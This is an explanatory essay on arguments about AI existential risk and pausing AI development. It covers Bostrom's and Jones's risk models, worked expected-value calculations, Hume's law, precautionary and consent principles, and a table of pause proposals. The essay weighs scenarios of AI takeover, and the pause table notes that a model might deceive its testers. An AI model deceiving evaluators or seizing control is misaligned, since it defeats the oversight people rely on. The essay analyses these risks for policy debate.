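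Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though the loss from delay seems to be an overwhelming argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a very long delay wastes only a small fraction of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. Ten million years is 1 per cent of a billion years, so he reckons that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

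The reference entry *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers often use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from never settling space at all, whereas his paper's subtitle refers to the loss from delay. Someone who confused the two could argue that delay causes astronomical waste, that astronomical waste is the worst thing that could happen, and that therefore nobody should delay anything.

Bostrom's conclusion requires several value premises, mainly that creating a happy person is good in much the same way as helping an existing one, that additional happy lives keep mattering however many there already are, and that welfare in the distant future counts about as much as welfare now. He allows some of these to be weaker. But people who think morality is about helping those who exist, not creating more people, would still reject the calculation.

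### The interests of people alive now

Bostrom noted in 2003 that such people have more reason to hurry, since they want existing people to live long enough to enjoy the benefits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he adopts their point of view. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with a fatal heart condition, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill them and reverse ageing.

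His simplest model assumes that people will live for another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, they will live for 1,400 years, about what they could expect if their risk of dying stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the probability that launching it kills everyone, a launch increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33 per cent.

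These limits come from comparing launching now with never launching. When people can wait while safety research continues, the model gives less extreme results. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, people should launch at once if the risk starts at 5 per cent, wait about eight months if it starts at 20 per cent, and wait more than nine years if it starts at 50 per cent.

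Some of these delays are too short because Bostrom's model simplifies mortality. It gives everyone a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, so that people live another 40 years on average. But most people are fairly young, and 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.75 per cent of the population a year. If a launch carried a 20 per cent risk, a year of research would reduce that risk by about two percentage points. On Bostrom's assumption, 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and four fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch. The delay would therefore lose about 2 per cent of the population, roughly as many people as the research would save. With a death rate of 0.75 per cent, it would lose only 0.6 per cent. Putting that death rate into Bostrom's formula raises the best delay from eight months to about eleven years.

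People alive now also have conflicting interests. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch and may not survive a long wait, so Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off favours speed. Someone who thinks seventy years is a full life and extra decades add little would give more weight to the young, who haven't had their seventy years yet. Bostrom rejects this view because old age might be far more enjoyable if people stayed healthy.

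In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom recommends moving quickly until the technology exists and then perhaps pausing briefly before using it fully. He adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, since a badly designed pause could do harm. In the discussion of the paper, he said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, though it may be part of a more complicated one.

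Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that existing people care about more than their own health and lifespan. He cares about future generations, for example, and thinks most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand years of life in exchange for a substantial risk that everyone dies. This is a good objection to treating Bostrom's numbers as a measure of what people want, but a weaker one to the comparison of risks, because people who refuse the offer may not have thought about how many will die without it.

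In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for the economic benefits of AI. His model includes people born later but discounts the future. It compares using AI with never using it, and assumes that without AI incomes grow by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The answer depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses value to people as they get richer. The table gives the largest acceptable risk if AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year.

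| How quickly extra income loses value | AI leaves the death rate unchanged | AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With γ at 3, even infinite income would justify a risk of only 2.6 per cent, because people who already have plenty gain little from more. People who risk their lives to live longer, by contrast, are risking years of life to gain more of them, and Jones's model doesn't assume that extra years lose value as extra income does.

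One of Jones's results seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*. When he discounts the future much less and assumes that AI makes incomes infinite and halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent. This is mainly because the choice in his model is between AI now and no AI ever. Refusing AI would then deprive all future generations of longer lives, whereas a delay would deprive only the people who live during it. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best if the risk can be reduced.

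He also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He notes that many people disagree. If a tenth of the population died, the survivors could rebuild and have children, but nobody could after extinction.

Concern for existing people isn't always a reason for haste. Jones (2025) estimates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. In most of the cases he considers, this justifies spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI, even if future generations count for nothing. Someone who cares only about existing people could therefore oppose a long pause and still support a very large budget for safety research.

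### Human self-government

Suppose AI systems take over, treat people kindly, and give everyone a long, healthy and pleasant life. People can complain, but they can never again change anything important. If only well-being matters, this may be an excellent outcome. Someone who thinks self-government matters in itself would see it as a great loss, much as a nation might resent a foreign ruler who governed it well.

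This value explains why many definitions of existential catastrophe include the permanent loss of self-government as well as extinction. It can also count against a pause. Bostrom warns that enforcing one might require a powerful system of control that pushes the world towards totalitarianism, and people under such a system would lose much of their say in how they are governed.

Häggström makes a related demand, that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. Consent also belongs with principles of action, because it is partly a matter of what people may do to one another. Meeting Häggström's demand would not guarantee that humans keep governing themselves, since a majority might freely vote to hand over all power for good.

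### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how these value claims can lead to different policies. Suppose a delay would cut the risk of an AI takeover from 10 to 5 per cent, but would reduce the value of the good outcome, in which people keep control, by a share c. Assume for now that the rule is to maximise expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. This is only one possible principle of action.

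Give the good outcome a value of 1 and a takeover a value of 0. Without the delay, the expected value is 0.90. With it, the expected value is 0.95(1 − c). The delay is worthwhile if

0.95(1 − c) > 0.90

so c must be below about 5.3 per cent.

If only people alive now count, c is the share of them who die during the delay, about 0.75 per cent a year. That makes c 3.75 per cent for a five-year delay, which passes the test, and 7.5 per cent for a ten-year delay, which fails. The longest delay that passes is about seven years. If the long future counts, c is close to zero, because ten years is a tiny fraction of a billion years, and both delays pass easily.

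A takeover may also have some value. If that value is a share v of the good outcome's value, the limit on c is about 5.3 per cent multiplied by (1 − v). If an AI successor civilisation would have 90 per cent of the value of a human one, the limit falls to about 0.5 per cent.

| Value of a takeover compared with the good outcome | Largest acceptable c | Longest delay, counting people alive now | Longest delay, counting a future of a billion years |
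|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.3% | 7 years | 53 million years |
| 20% | 4.2% | 5.6 years | 42 million years |
| 90% | 0.5% | 8 months | 5 million years |
| 100% | 0% | None | None |

The last column shows that Barnett's point changes the conclusion of Bostrom's original argument only if AI successors would be almost exactly as valuable as humanity, or more so. Even if they would be 90 per cent as valuable, a utilitarian who cares equally about the whole future should still accept a ten-year delay that halves the risk.

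Delay matters much more to people who discount the future slightly, perhaps because the future is hard to predict. At a discount rate of 0.2 per cent a year, a ten-year delay loses about 2 per cent of the future's value. That is well below the 5.3 per cent limit but well above the 0.5 per cent limit, so whether the delay is worthwhile would depend on the value of an AI civilisation.

The rows with a value above zero apply to people alive now only if they survive the takeover. Someone who cares only about well-being might value the kindly AI government at 90 per cent, in which case they should reject even a one-year delay. Someone who thinks self-government is most of what matters might value that government at 20 per cent and should accept a five-year delay. These two people could disagree about the policy even if they agreed about every probability.

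The calculation assumes that the delay would halve the risk. If a ten-year pause only reduced it from 2 to 1 per cent, as in an example of Barnett's, a delay of little more than a year would cancel the benefit to people alive now. The calculation also assumes that successful AI would prevent every death as soon as it arrived. If it would prevent only half of them, c would be half as large, and the ten-year delay would pass the test. The calculation ignores the ordinary years of life people would have during the delay even if a takeover followed, which makes waiting look slightly worse than it is. It also treats all deaths alike, although most of the people who died while waiting would be old and a takeover could kill people of every age.

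## Moving from what is bad to what ought to be done

Two people can agree that a ten-year delay would halve the risk of an AI takeover, and about the delay's downsides, but disagree about whether governments ought to impose it. One thinks that governments ought to do whatever has the highest expected value, while the other thinks that they may not forbid research that will probably harm nobody. They disagree about the principle of action, the third of the four steps.

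### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume remarked that writers on morality begin by describing God or human affairs and then, without explanation, start saying what people ought to do. Later philosophers turned his remark into a rule, often called Hume's law, that premises which only describe how things are never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do.

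The columnist's argument for government approval of AI models shows why the rule is plausible. A reader can accept every premise about the models, the companies and the effects of the law, and still deny that Congress ought to pass it because he thinks the state must never license what people publish. His view may be wrong, but it doesn't contradict any of those premises.

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior, himself a New Zealander, showed that Hume's law is false as it stands. Charles Pigden (2025), in a review of *Barriers to Entailment*, presents Prior's case as a dilemma built from two arguments. One of them runs:

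1. Many people in England drink tea.
2. Therefore, either many people in England drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. (From 1)

This is valid, because "either A or B" is true whenever A is true. If line 2 counts as a moral statement, a moral conclusion has followed from a purely factual premise. If line 2 doesn't count as a moral statement, it can serve as a factual premise in the other argument:

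1. It is not true that many people in England drink tea.
2. Either many people in England drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
3. Therefore, all New Zealanders ought to be shot. (From 1 and 2)

This is valid too, and its conclusion is certainly moral. Hume's law therefore fails whichever way people classify the "either–or" statement.

Pigden's own reply, which he first gave in 1989, is that the moral words in the tea-drinker's first conclusion don't affect the argument's validity. Replacing "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs" leaves the argument valid. He proved a restricted rule that if a moral term appears only in the conclusion of a valid argument, replacing it with any non-moral term keeps the argument valid. The proof assumes that "ought" is not a logical word like "or".

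Gillian Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment* (2023) gives a version that doesn't need this assumption. She imagines keeping all the facts fixed and changing only which possible situations count as ideal. "Many people in England drink tea" stays true through every such change, so it is descriptive. "All New Zealanders ought to be shot" would be true if the ideal situations were those in which everyone shoots New Zealanders, and false otherwise, so it is normative. Russell proved that descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion only if they guarantee it whatever counts as ideal. The fact that many people in England drink tea does guarantee the "either–or" statement whatever counts as ideal, so the statement gives no guidance about New Zealanders. The second argument doesn't break her rule, because its premises, taken together, depend on what counts as ideal.

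Russell proves similar rules for other kinds of statement. For example, premises about the past don't entail substantive conclusions about the future. A forecaster who infers from ten years of progress that AI will keep improving needs a premise linking past progress to future progress. Pigden points out that nobody takes this to show that statements about the future can't be true or false, so Hume's law doesn't show that moral claims can't be either.

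Some philosophers look for exceptions to the rule that a conclusion about what ought to be done needs a premise about what ought to be done. John Searle argued that if Jones has promised to pay someone five dollars, it follows that Jones ought to pay. By the same reasoning, an AI company that has promised to publish its safety tests ought to publish them. But it does no harm to add the premise that people ought to keep their promises unless there is a strong reason not to, and a critic can then ask whether there is such a reason.

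Other "oughts" depend on a goal. A poisoner whose victim recovers may think he ought to have used more poison, meaning only that more poison would have worked. "Governments ought to halt AI if they want to remove the danger" may be true in the same sense, but it doesn't imply that removing the danger is worth the benefits lost by halting AI. An argument for a policy therefore needs a principle about how to act among its premises, and people have proposed several.

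### Maximising expected value

The best-known principle is that *whoever faces a choice ought to take the option with the highest expected value*. An argument that uses it needs premises giving the probability and value of the outcomes of every option. If one premise is that continued development carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, others must give the probability of extinction from any cause under a halt and a value for each outcome.

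An argument that uses the word "risk" may leave out a number without the reader noticing. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, notes that engineers use the word both for the probability of an unwanted event and for that probability multiplied by how bad the event would be. If an adviser uses the second sense to tell a minister that AI poses a greater risk than pandemics, the minister might wrongly conclude that an AI disaster is more likely than a pandemic.

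Critics object that the principle lets tiny probabilities of vast stakes determine every decision. Suppose a stranger tells the minister that unless she pays him a thousand pounds, he will release a program that prevents 10²³ future people from existing. She thinks there is one chance in 10¹⁵ that he can do it. The expected loss is a hundred million lives, so under the principle she ought to pay. If she thinks the chance is smaller, he can raise the number of people he threatens until the principle again implies that she ought to pay.

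She could reply that paying might also cause a disaster, for example by encouraging better-equipped blackmailers, but nothing guarantees that such remote possibilities cancel out. She would do better to ignore probabilities below some threshold, though the threshold must apply to a whole activity rather than to each part of it. If ten thousand laboratories each ran a one-in-two-million risk of destroying humanity, each risk might fall below the threshold, but the combined risk would be about half a per cent.

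If the threshold is, for example, one in a million, the objection doesn't apply to an argument that starts from a 10 per cent risk, which is not much smaller than the risk in Russian roulette. It does count against the argument that a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk would justify a ban because so many future lives are at stake.

### Precaution

A precautionary principle is meant for decisions in which nobody has reliable probabilities. The simplest version, which decision theorists call maximin, is to choose the option with the best worst case. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, depending on the circumstances. Because 6 is more than 5, maximin selects the first option even if the second is 99 per cent likely to yield 15, though few people would then choose the first.

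The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls. As an exact premise, his principle is roughly this: *if decision-makers cannot reliably estimate the probabilities, care relatively little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, would face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives, and are considering only realistic outcomes, then they ought to choose the option with the best worst case.*

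In *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, Gardiner (2004) argued that some of the possible outcomes of climate change were catastrophic, that their probabilities were largely unknown, and that stabilising emissions would cost about 2 per cent of world production. He quoted the economist Thomas Schelling's estimate that, at this cost, Americans' incomes would double by 2062 instead of 2060.

AI fits the conditions for precaution less neatly. Carlsmith's estimate of the risk ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, so there is good reason to doubt the probabilities, and extinction is unacceptable to almost everyone. The hardest condition to defend is that people care little about the potential gains, because Bostrom's patient with a fatal heart condition cares a great deal about what superintelligence might offer. A supporter of precaution can say that people in rich countries would gain little from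 more wealth, but it is less plausible to say the same of another fifty healthy years.

The risk claim for this principle is that extinction is a realistic possibility. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, explains why such a threshold is necessary. Without one, the mere thought that 5G telephone masts might ruin everyone's health would justify taking them down. Hopster accepts the common view that greater possible harms require less evidence before acting, but only once the evidence has shown that the harm is a realistic possibility. The size of an imagined harm therefore cannot make up for having almost no evidence. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* does not rule out an intelligence explosion, but the principle would still require evidence that one is a realistic possibility.

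Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, objects that precaution forbids both acting and not acting. If governments must prevent every possible threat to health or safety, they must regulate a new medicine because it might kill people, and must not regulate it because delaying it might kill people. The encyclopedia replies that this objection applies only to a version of precaution few people hold, since most versions cover only severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal.

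Gardiner's principle also avoids the charge of contradiction because it compares worst cases and, if they are equally bad, recommends neither option over the other. With AI, continued development might cause human extinction, but a halt might leave humanity without defences against an engineered pandemic that kills everyone. If both are realistic possibilities, the two options have the same worst case. Someone who uses precaution to support a halt therefore needs either the premise that extinction is a realistic possibility only if development continues, or some way of comparing the two routes to extinction.

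"Precaution" can also mean different rules. The encyclopedia takes an example from Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying. According to one scientific opinion, adding iron acetate will save it. According to a second, the lake will recover anyway, and according to a third, it will die anyway. The lake's death would have a value of −12, and the iron's effect on animals that drink the water would have a value of −5.

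| | Only iron can save the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12, rather than −17 if people add the iron. Another rule, minimax regret, is to minimise the largest possible gap between what people get and the best they could have got in the same circumstances. That gap is at most 5 if they add the iron but can reach 7 if they do nothing, so this rule favours adding it. Both rules sound cautious, but minimax regret counts missed benefits, so it supports a halt on AI less than maximin does.

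Other precautionary principles assign the burden of proof. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that the developers of artificial general intelligence should have to show that its risks are manageable, and says explicitly that this does not entail a prohibition. An argument for a ban would also need the premises that the developers have failed to show that the risks are manageable and that governments ought to ban whatever fails such a test.

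*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects Gardiner's whole approach. It argues that several practices from navigation match people's intuitions about caution better than his principle does, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong. This objection matters less for testing an argument than for choosing a general theory, because someone who states one precautionary rule exactly can be right about AI even if no single rule covers every case.

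### Consent

Many people would object to a private company gambling with their lives even if the gamble had a high expected value. They might hold that *nobody ought to impose a serious risk of death on other people without their consent*.

Applying this principle requires a claim that specifies who imposes the risk, who bears it, how large it is for each person, and whether they have agreed to it. The claim "AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction this century" leaves much of this unspecified. If most of the danger comes after 2080, people who are now seventy bear very little of it, and many of those who bear the most are not yet born and cannot consent.

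The obvious objection is that almost everything people do puts others at some risk, even making toast, as the philosopher Martin Smith points out. A strict right against risk would forbid driving too, and *Risk Ethics* calls such an extension of rights "socially untenable". The word "serious" in the premise responds to this problem by implying a threshold. But nobody has found an obvious place for it, and *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) argues that the problem seems fatal without a good account of the threshold. The paper also considers allowing people to infringe the right if they pay compensation. That might work for a dented car, but human extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation.

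Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) offers a better reply. Everyone has a right not to face risks from others, but an equitable system of risk-taking can override that right if it works to the advantage of each person exposed. Driving arguably meets this condition, because most people who face danger from other people's cars also benefit from cars, ambulances and food deliveries. However, *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* notes that philosophers widely assume that driving is permissible but have seldom examined the question.

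Whether AI development qualifies for Hansson's exception depends on disputed facts. The owners of an AI company may become enormously rich, while a farmer who never uses its products faces the same risk of extinction. But if superintelligence cured most diseases and its makers shared the cures, the farmer might gain more than the owners. An opponent of AI development can therefore accept the exception but argue that it does not apply, because the companies have given no credible guarantee of sharing.

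If a risk falls on everyone and each person must consent, one refusal among eight billion people is enough to stop the project. Häggström asks only for the consent of a solid majority, but a majority cannot literally consent for the minority, so his demand needs a premise about when a collective decision binds those who voted against it. The consent principle also applies to whoever imposes the risk, in this case the AI companies. To conclude that governments ought to stop them, the argument needs another premise about what governments should do when companies violate people's rights.

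### When the risk claim doesn't fit the principle

A risk claim and a principle of action can both be true and still fail to connect:

1. It is a realistic possibility that continued development of advanced AI will cause human extinction.
2. Governments ought to take the option with the highest expected value.
3. Therefore, governments ought to halt the development of advanced AI. (From 1 and 2)

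According to the encyclopedia, David Resnik, who defends a precautionary principle, holds that a threat can be plausible even if people think it almost impossible. Suppose the probability of extinction from AI is one in a billion, which amounts to about eight expected deaths, counting only people alive now. Suppose also that AI would cure cancer and that a halt would prevent the cure. Then both premises are true but governments ought not to halt AI, so the argument is invalid.

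Treating the possible outcomes as equally likely does not fill the gap, because the resulting probabilities depend on how people happen to describe the future and so are not evidence about AI. Extinction gets a probability of 50 per cent if the only other outcome is survival, but a third if survival is divided into "AI helps people" and "AI changes little". Hansson calls treating such unknowns as if they were odds in a casino the "tuxedo fallacy".

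An argument from expected value doesn't always need an exact probability, however. Suppose a halt would remove the risk completely but reduce the value of a good future by 2 per cent. The halt would then be worthwhile if the risk were above 2 per cent, so an estimate of between 5 and 40 per cent would be precise enough. The arguer has to defend that range and the estimate of the lost value.

Mismatches happen in the other direction too. Someone who has excellent evidence that the risk is 10 per cent cannot use Gardiner's principle, which applies only when reliable probabilities are lacking. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes attending to the worst case because the probabilities are unknown from the view that worse outcomes deserve more weight. Someone with good evidence for 10 per cent could appeal to the second idea, but would need to state it as a different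 principle.

An estimate of expected deaths is likewise not enough to apply the consent principle, because it doesn't show whether anyone has imposed a risk on people against their will. A country might expect a hundred of its firefighters to die next year, but firefighters have agreed to face danger.

### Not knowing what AI's goals ought to be

A writer on an online forum starts from Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". The writer argues that nobody has solved moral philosophy, so nobody knows what goals a powerful AI ought to have. This ignorance does little harm when the technology is weak. A child who hits her brother with a foam sword may have the wrong goals, but nobody gets hurt. With a technology as powerful as nuclear weapons, a small moral mistake could become an atrocity. The writer concludes that people must not build powerful AI until they have solved moral philosophy, and calls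 for a global moratorium.

In short form, it runs:

1. People don't know what goals powerful AI ought to have.
2. Building powerful AI involves giving it goals.
3. Therefore, people must not build powerful AI. (From 1 and 2)

Line 1 contains the word "ought", but it is only a claim about what people don't know, so it doesn't supply the normative premise that Hume's law requires. Similarly, "Nobody knows which drug the patient ought to take" doesn't imply that the patient ought to take none. To reach its conclusion, the argument needs a premise about how to act under moral ignorance, such as *if people don't know what goals something powerful ought to have, they must not create it*.

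A premise that forbids acting on unsolved moral questions is too strong. It would have ruled out founding modern states, whose founders gave them armies, courts and constitutions without having solved moral philosophy. Restricting the premise to cases where mistakes would be catastrophic and permanent would exempt most states and still cover superintelligence. But choosing not to build AI also depends on unsolved moral questions, including how much future people matter, and the choice is permanent for those who die while they wait. The premise would then forbid both building AI and refusing to build it.

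A more defensible premise relies on the value of keeping options open. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974 that people who are uncertain and may learn more later should give extra weight to a reversible step over a permanent one. For example, people who leave a rainforest standing can still decide to cut it down next year, an choice they lose once it is gone. On this view, the forum argument needs the premise that *when people don't know which goals are right, and can postpone an irreversible choice of goals until they know more, they ought to postpone it if the downsides of waiting are tolerable*.

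This is plausible, but the author must then defend two more claims. The first is that the losses from waiting would be tolerable, which depends on the calculation of what a delay would lose. The second is that people have a fair chance of learning more. Philosophers have argued about morality for well over two thousand years without agreeing, so waiting until they agree might mean waiting forever, in which case the moratorium doesn't keep both options open.

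The argument also assumes that people have to choose between giving AI the right goals and giving it none. A doctor who doesn't know which of two operations an unconscious patient would want may be able to stabilise him and ask when he wakes up. Developers might similarly give AI modest goals that people can revise. The forum author would answer that an AI that obeys its operators gives them the power to decide everyone's future. That is a serious objection to obedience as a modest goal, but showing that every such goal is unacceptable would take a separate argument.

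### The miners puzzle

Overlooking a middle option can also make a bad argument look valid. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) describes ten miners who are all in one shaft, either A or B, as flood water rises. Rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in, and have enough sandbags to block only one. If they block the miners' shaft, everyone lives. If they block the empty shaft, all the water runs into the miners' shaft and everyone dies. If they block neither, both shafts half fill and only the lowest miner drowns.

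| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | Nobody dies | Ten die |
| Block shaft B | Ten die | Nobody dies |
| Block neither | One dies | One dies |

If the two shafts are equally likely, blocking either one leads to an expected five deaths, and blocking neither leads to one. Nearly everyone agrees that the rescuers ought to block neither. But the following argument seems to show otherwise:

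1. If the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block shaft A.
2. If the miners are in shaft B, the rescuers ought to block shaft B.
3. Either the miners are in shaft A or they are in shaft B.
4. Therefore, either the rescuers ought to block shaft A or they ought to block shaft B. (From 1, 2 and 3)

Each step looks valid. Suppose the miners are in A. By line 1, the rescuers ought to block A, so line 4 is true. Suppose instead that they are in B. By line 2, the rescuers ought to block B, so line 4 is still true. The miners must be in one shaft or the other, so line 4 seems to follow.

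Kolodny and MacFarlane explain this by saying that what people ought to do depends on what they know. Someone who considers line 1 imagines adding "the miners are in A" to the rescuers' information, in which case they ought to block A. But the miners can be in A without the rescuers knowing it, and then it is not true that the rescuers ought to block A. Line 1 and its "if" part would both be true, but its "then" part would be false.

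This is a counterexample to modus ponens, the form "if A, then B; A; therefore B", which most logicians regard as beyond doubt. Kolodny and MacFarlane accept that modus ponens is invalid for ordinary "if" sentences, though not for the material conditional. They say it is still safe to use when people know that the "if" part is true, or when the "then" part doesn't depend on anyone's information. For example, if the miners in A have a jackhammer and those in B have a blowtorch, then the trapped miners have one or the other, whatever the rescuers know.

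Other philosophers think giving up modus ponens goes too far. Willer argues in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts* that a theory of "if" and "ought" can solve the puzzle and keep the rule. The debate continues in work such as Caso's *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026). People don't have to settle which rule of logic is at fault to recognise that the rescuers shouldn't act on the argument.

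### Go ahead or ban?

The same pattern appears in arguments about AI. Here "alignment" means getting powerful AI to do what people want:

1. If alignment is easy, governments ought to let development go ahead.
2. If alignment is hard, governments ought to ban it.
3. Alignment is either easy or hard.
4. Therefore, governments ought either to let development go ahead or to ban it. (From 1, 2 and 3)

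The argument leaves out hedged options, such as letting development continue slowly and stopping it if tests go badly. The table gives invented values for three options, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible result to 100 for the best.

| Option | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 100 | 0 |
| Hedge | 90 | 30 |
| Ban | 40 | 40 |

Hedging is never the best option in hindsight, because going ahead is better if alignment is easy and a ban is better if it is hard. But if alignment has a 50 per cent chance of being easy, hedging has an expected value of 60, compared with 50 for going ahead and 40 for a ban. On these figures, hedging has the highest expected value whenever that chance is between about 17 and 75 per cent.

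The figures don't show that a real hedge would work. Someone might think that slow development would kill everyone just as surely as fast development. They would put 0 in place of 30, hedging would never be better than going ahead, and the choice would indeed be between going ahead and a ban. But the pessimist has to argue that slow development is just as deadly, because that doesn't follow from the fact that alignment is either easy or hard.

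Kolodny and MacFarlane describe a related mistake, in which someone infers where the miners are from what the rescuers ought to do. Someone could make the same mistake about AI by starting from the premise that if alignment is hard, governments ought to ban AI. They could then argue that governments ought to hedge, so it is not true that they ought to ban AI, and therefore alignment is not hard. But nobody can find out how hard a technical problem is by working out what people should do when they don't know how hard it is.

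### Two senses of "ought"

Many philosophers would explain the puzzle by saying that "ought" has two senses. In the objective sense, people ought to do what is best given all the facts, including those nobody knows. In the subjective sense, they ought to do what is best given what they know. On this view, the premises about the miners are true in the objective sense, and so is the conclusion that the rescuers ought to block one shaft or the other. That conclusion is compatible with the subjective claim that they ought to block neither. The argument is therefore valid, but anyone who uses its conclusion to rule out blocking neither shaft is equivocating.

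Kolodny and MacFarlane object that advice makes no sense on this view. Suppose a rescuer says, "I ought to block neither shaft", and an adviser who knows where the miners are answers, "No, you ought to block shaft A." They seem to disagree, but if the rescuer means the subjective "ought" and the adviser means the objective one, both are right and there is no disagreement.

They add a case in which two senses are not enough. This adviser doesn't know where the miners are, but does know how the water will flow:

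| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | One dies | One dies |
| Block shaft B | Ten die | Nobody dies |
| Block neither | Nobody dies | Ten die |

The adviser says that the rescuers ought to block shaft A, which guarantees that nine miners survive. Blocking A is not the best option given all the facts, since one of the other options would save everybody. Nor is it the best option given what the rescuers know, because as far as they can tell, blocking neither shaft is the option that saves nine. So the adviser would need a third sense of "ought", and a different adviser might need a fourth.

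These are good reasons to doubt that the dictionary should list two meanings, but the distinction still helps people write clear arguments, because they can say whose information they have in mind. For example, "If alignment is hard, governments ought to ban AI" becomes "if governments learn that alignment is hard, they ought to ban AI". The premise that alignment is either easy or hard then no longer implies that governments ought either to go ahead with AI or to ban it, because they may not have learned which it is.

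The puzzle also affects what people may conclude from uncertain premises. Suppose the rescuers are 80 per cent sure that the miners are in shaft A. By Adams's theorem, they should be at least 80 per cent sure that they ought to block it, but only in the objective sense of "ought". Blocking A would lead to an expected two deaths, compared with one if they block neither, so they should leave both shafts open unless they are more than 90 per cent sure where the miners are. Likewise, someone who is 80 per cent sure that AI is dangerous enough to ban can't conclude that a ban is probably the right decision now. It is safer to put the uncertainty inside the risk claim, as the four-step argument does with "at least 10 per cent", and to use a principle about how to respond to a risk of that size.

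## Moving from a general duty to a particular policy

People who agree that governments ought to reduce the risk from AI can still disagree about every law that anyone proposes. Campaigners sometimes skip over this:

1. Governments ought to reduce the risk from advanced AI.
2. A pause in AI development would reduce the risk.
3. Therefore, governments ought to impose a pause. (From 1 and 2)

A householder ought to reduce the risk of fire, and keeping every room ankle-deep in water would reduce it. But the water would ruin the house and a smoke alarm would do more good, so she ought not to flood it. The argument for a pause has the same form, so it is invalid. To repair it, a supporter of a pause has to spell out the policy claim:

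1. Governments ought to reduce the risk from advanced AI.
2. *Efficacy.* A pause on certain stated terms would greatly reduce the risk.
3. *Side effects.* The harm this pause did in other ways would not outweigh that benefit.
4. *Alternatives.* This pause would be better overall than anything else governments can do about the risk.
5. *Feasibility.* Governments can impose this pause and keep it in force.
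6. *Principle of action.* If governments ought to reduce a risk, and can take a measure that meets the conditions in lines 2 to 4, then they ought to take it.
7. Therefore, governments ought to impose this pause. (From 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6)

"This pause" must refer to the same policy on every line of the argument. It would be equivocation to argue that the pause would work by imagining a worldwide halt lasting decades, and that it is feasible by imagining a few companies stopping for six months.

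### Which pause?

In 2023 a group of forecasters, activists and researchers debated whether to pause AI. *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the debate, reports that they all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what "pause" meant. It sorts their proposals roughly as follows.

| Proposal | Terms | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Companies stop training more powerful models for about six months | Most companies need that long to prepare their next big model anyway |
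| Surgical pause | The leading developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for slightly less time than their lead over less careful rivals | Nobody may know when that moment has come or how long the lead is |
| Regulatory pause | Development stops until a regulator is ready to test new models | A model might deceive the testers, or be dangerous even during the tests |
| Total stop | Nobody develops more powerful models | Better chips and methods may eventually let people train dangerous AI on a laptop |

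Thousands of people had signed an open letter asking for the simple pause, but the organisers couldn't find anyone to defend it. Signatories had used the letter to show support for one of the stronger proposals. David Manheim, who favoured a regulatory pause, said afterwards that many opponents had been arguing against something its supporters didn't want.

Even the term "regulatory pause" leaves many details unspecified. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* points out that a credible pause needs rules about what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Some supporters of a halt have drafted an international agreement on superintelligence to settle such details. Critics can test a draft like that much more easily than a general proposal to pause.

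### Belrose's argument that a pause would backfire

The AI researcher Nora Belrose opposed a pause in the 2023 debate. Her case, as *Pause For Thought* reports it, comes to roughly this:

1. A pause would deprive safety researchers of more advanced models to study, move work to less careful developers, and lead to a sudden jump in AI's abilities when it ended.
2. These effects would increase the risk more than the extra time would reduce it.
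3. Therefore, a pause would increase the risk. (From 1 and 2)

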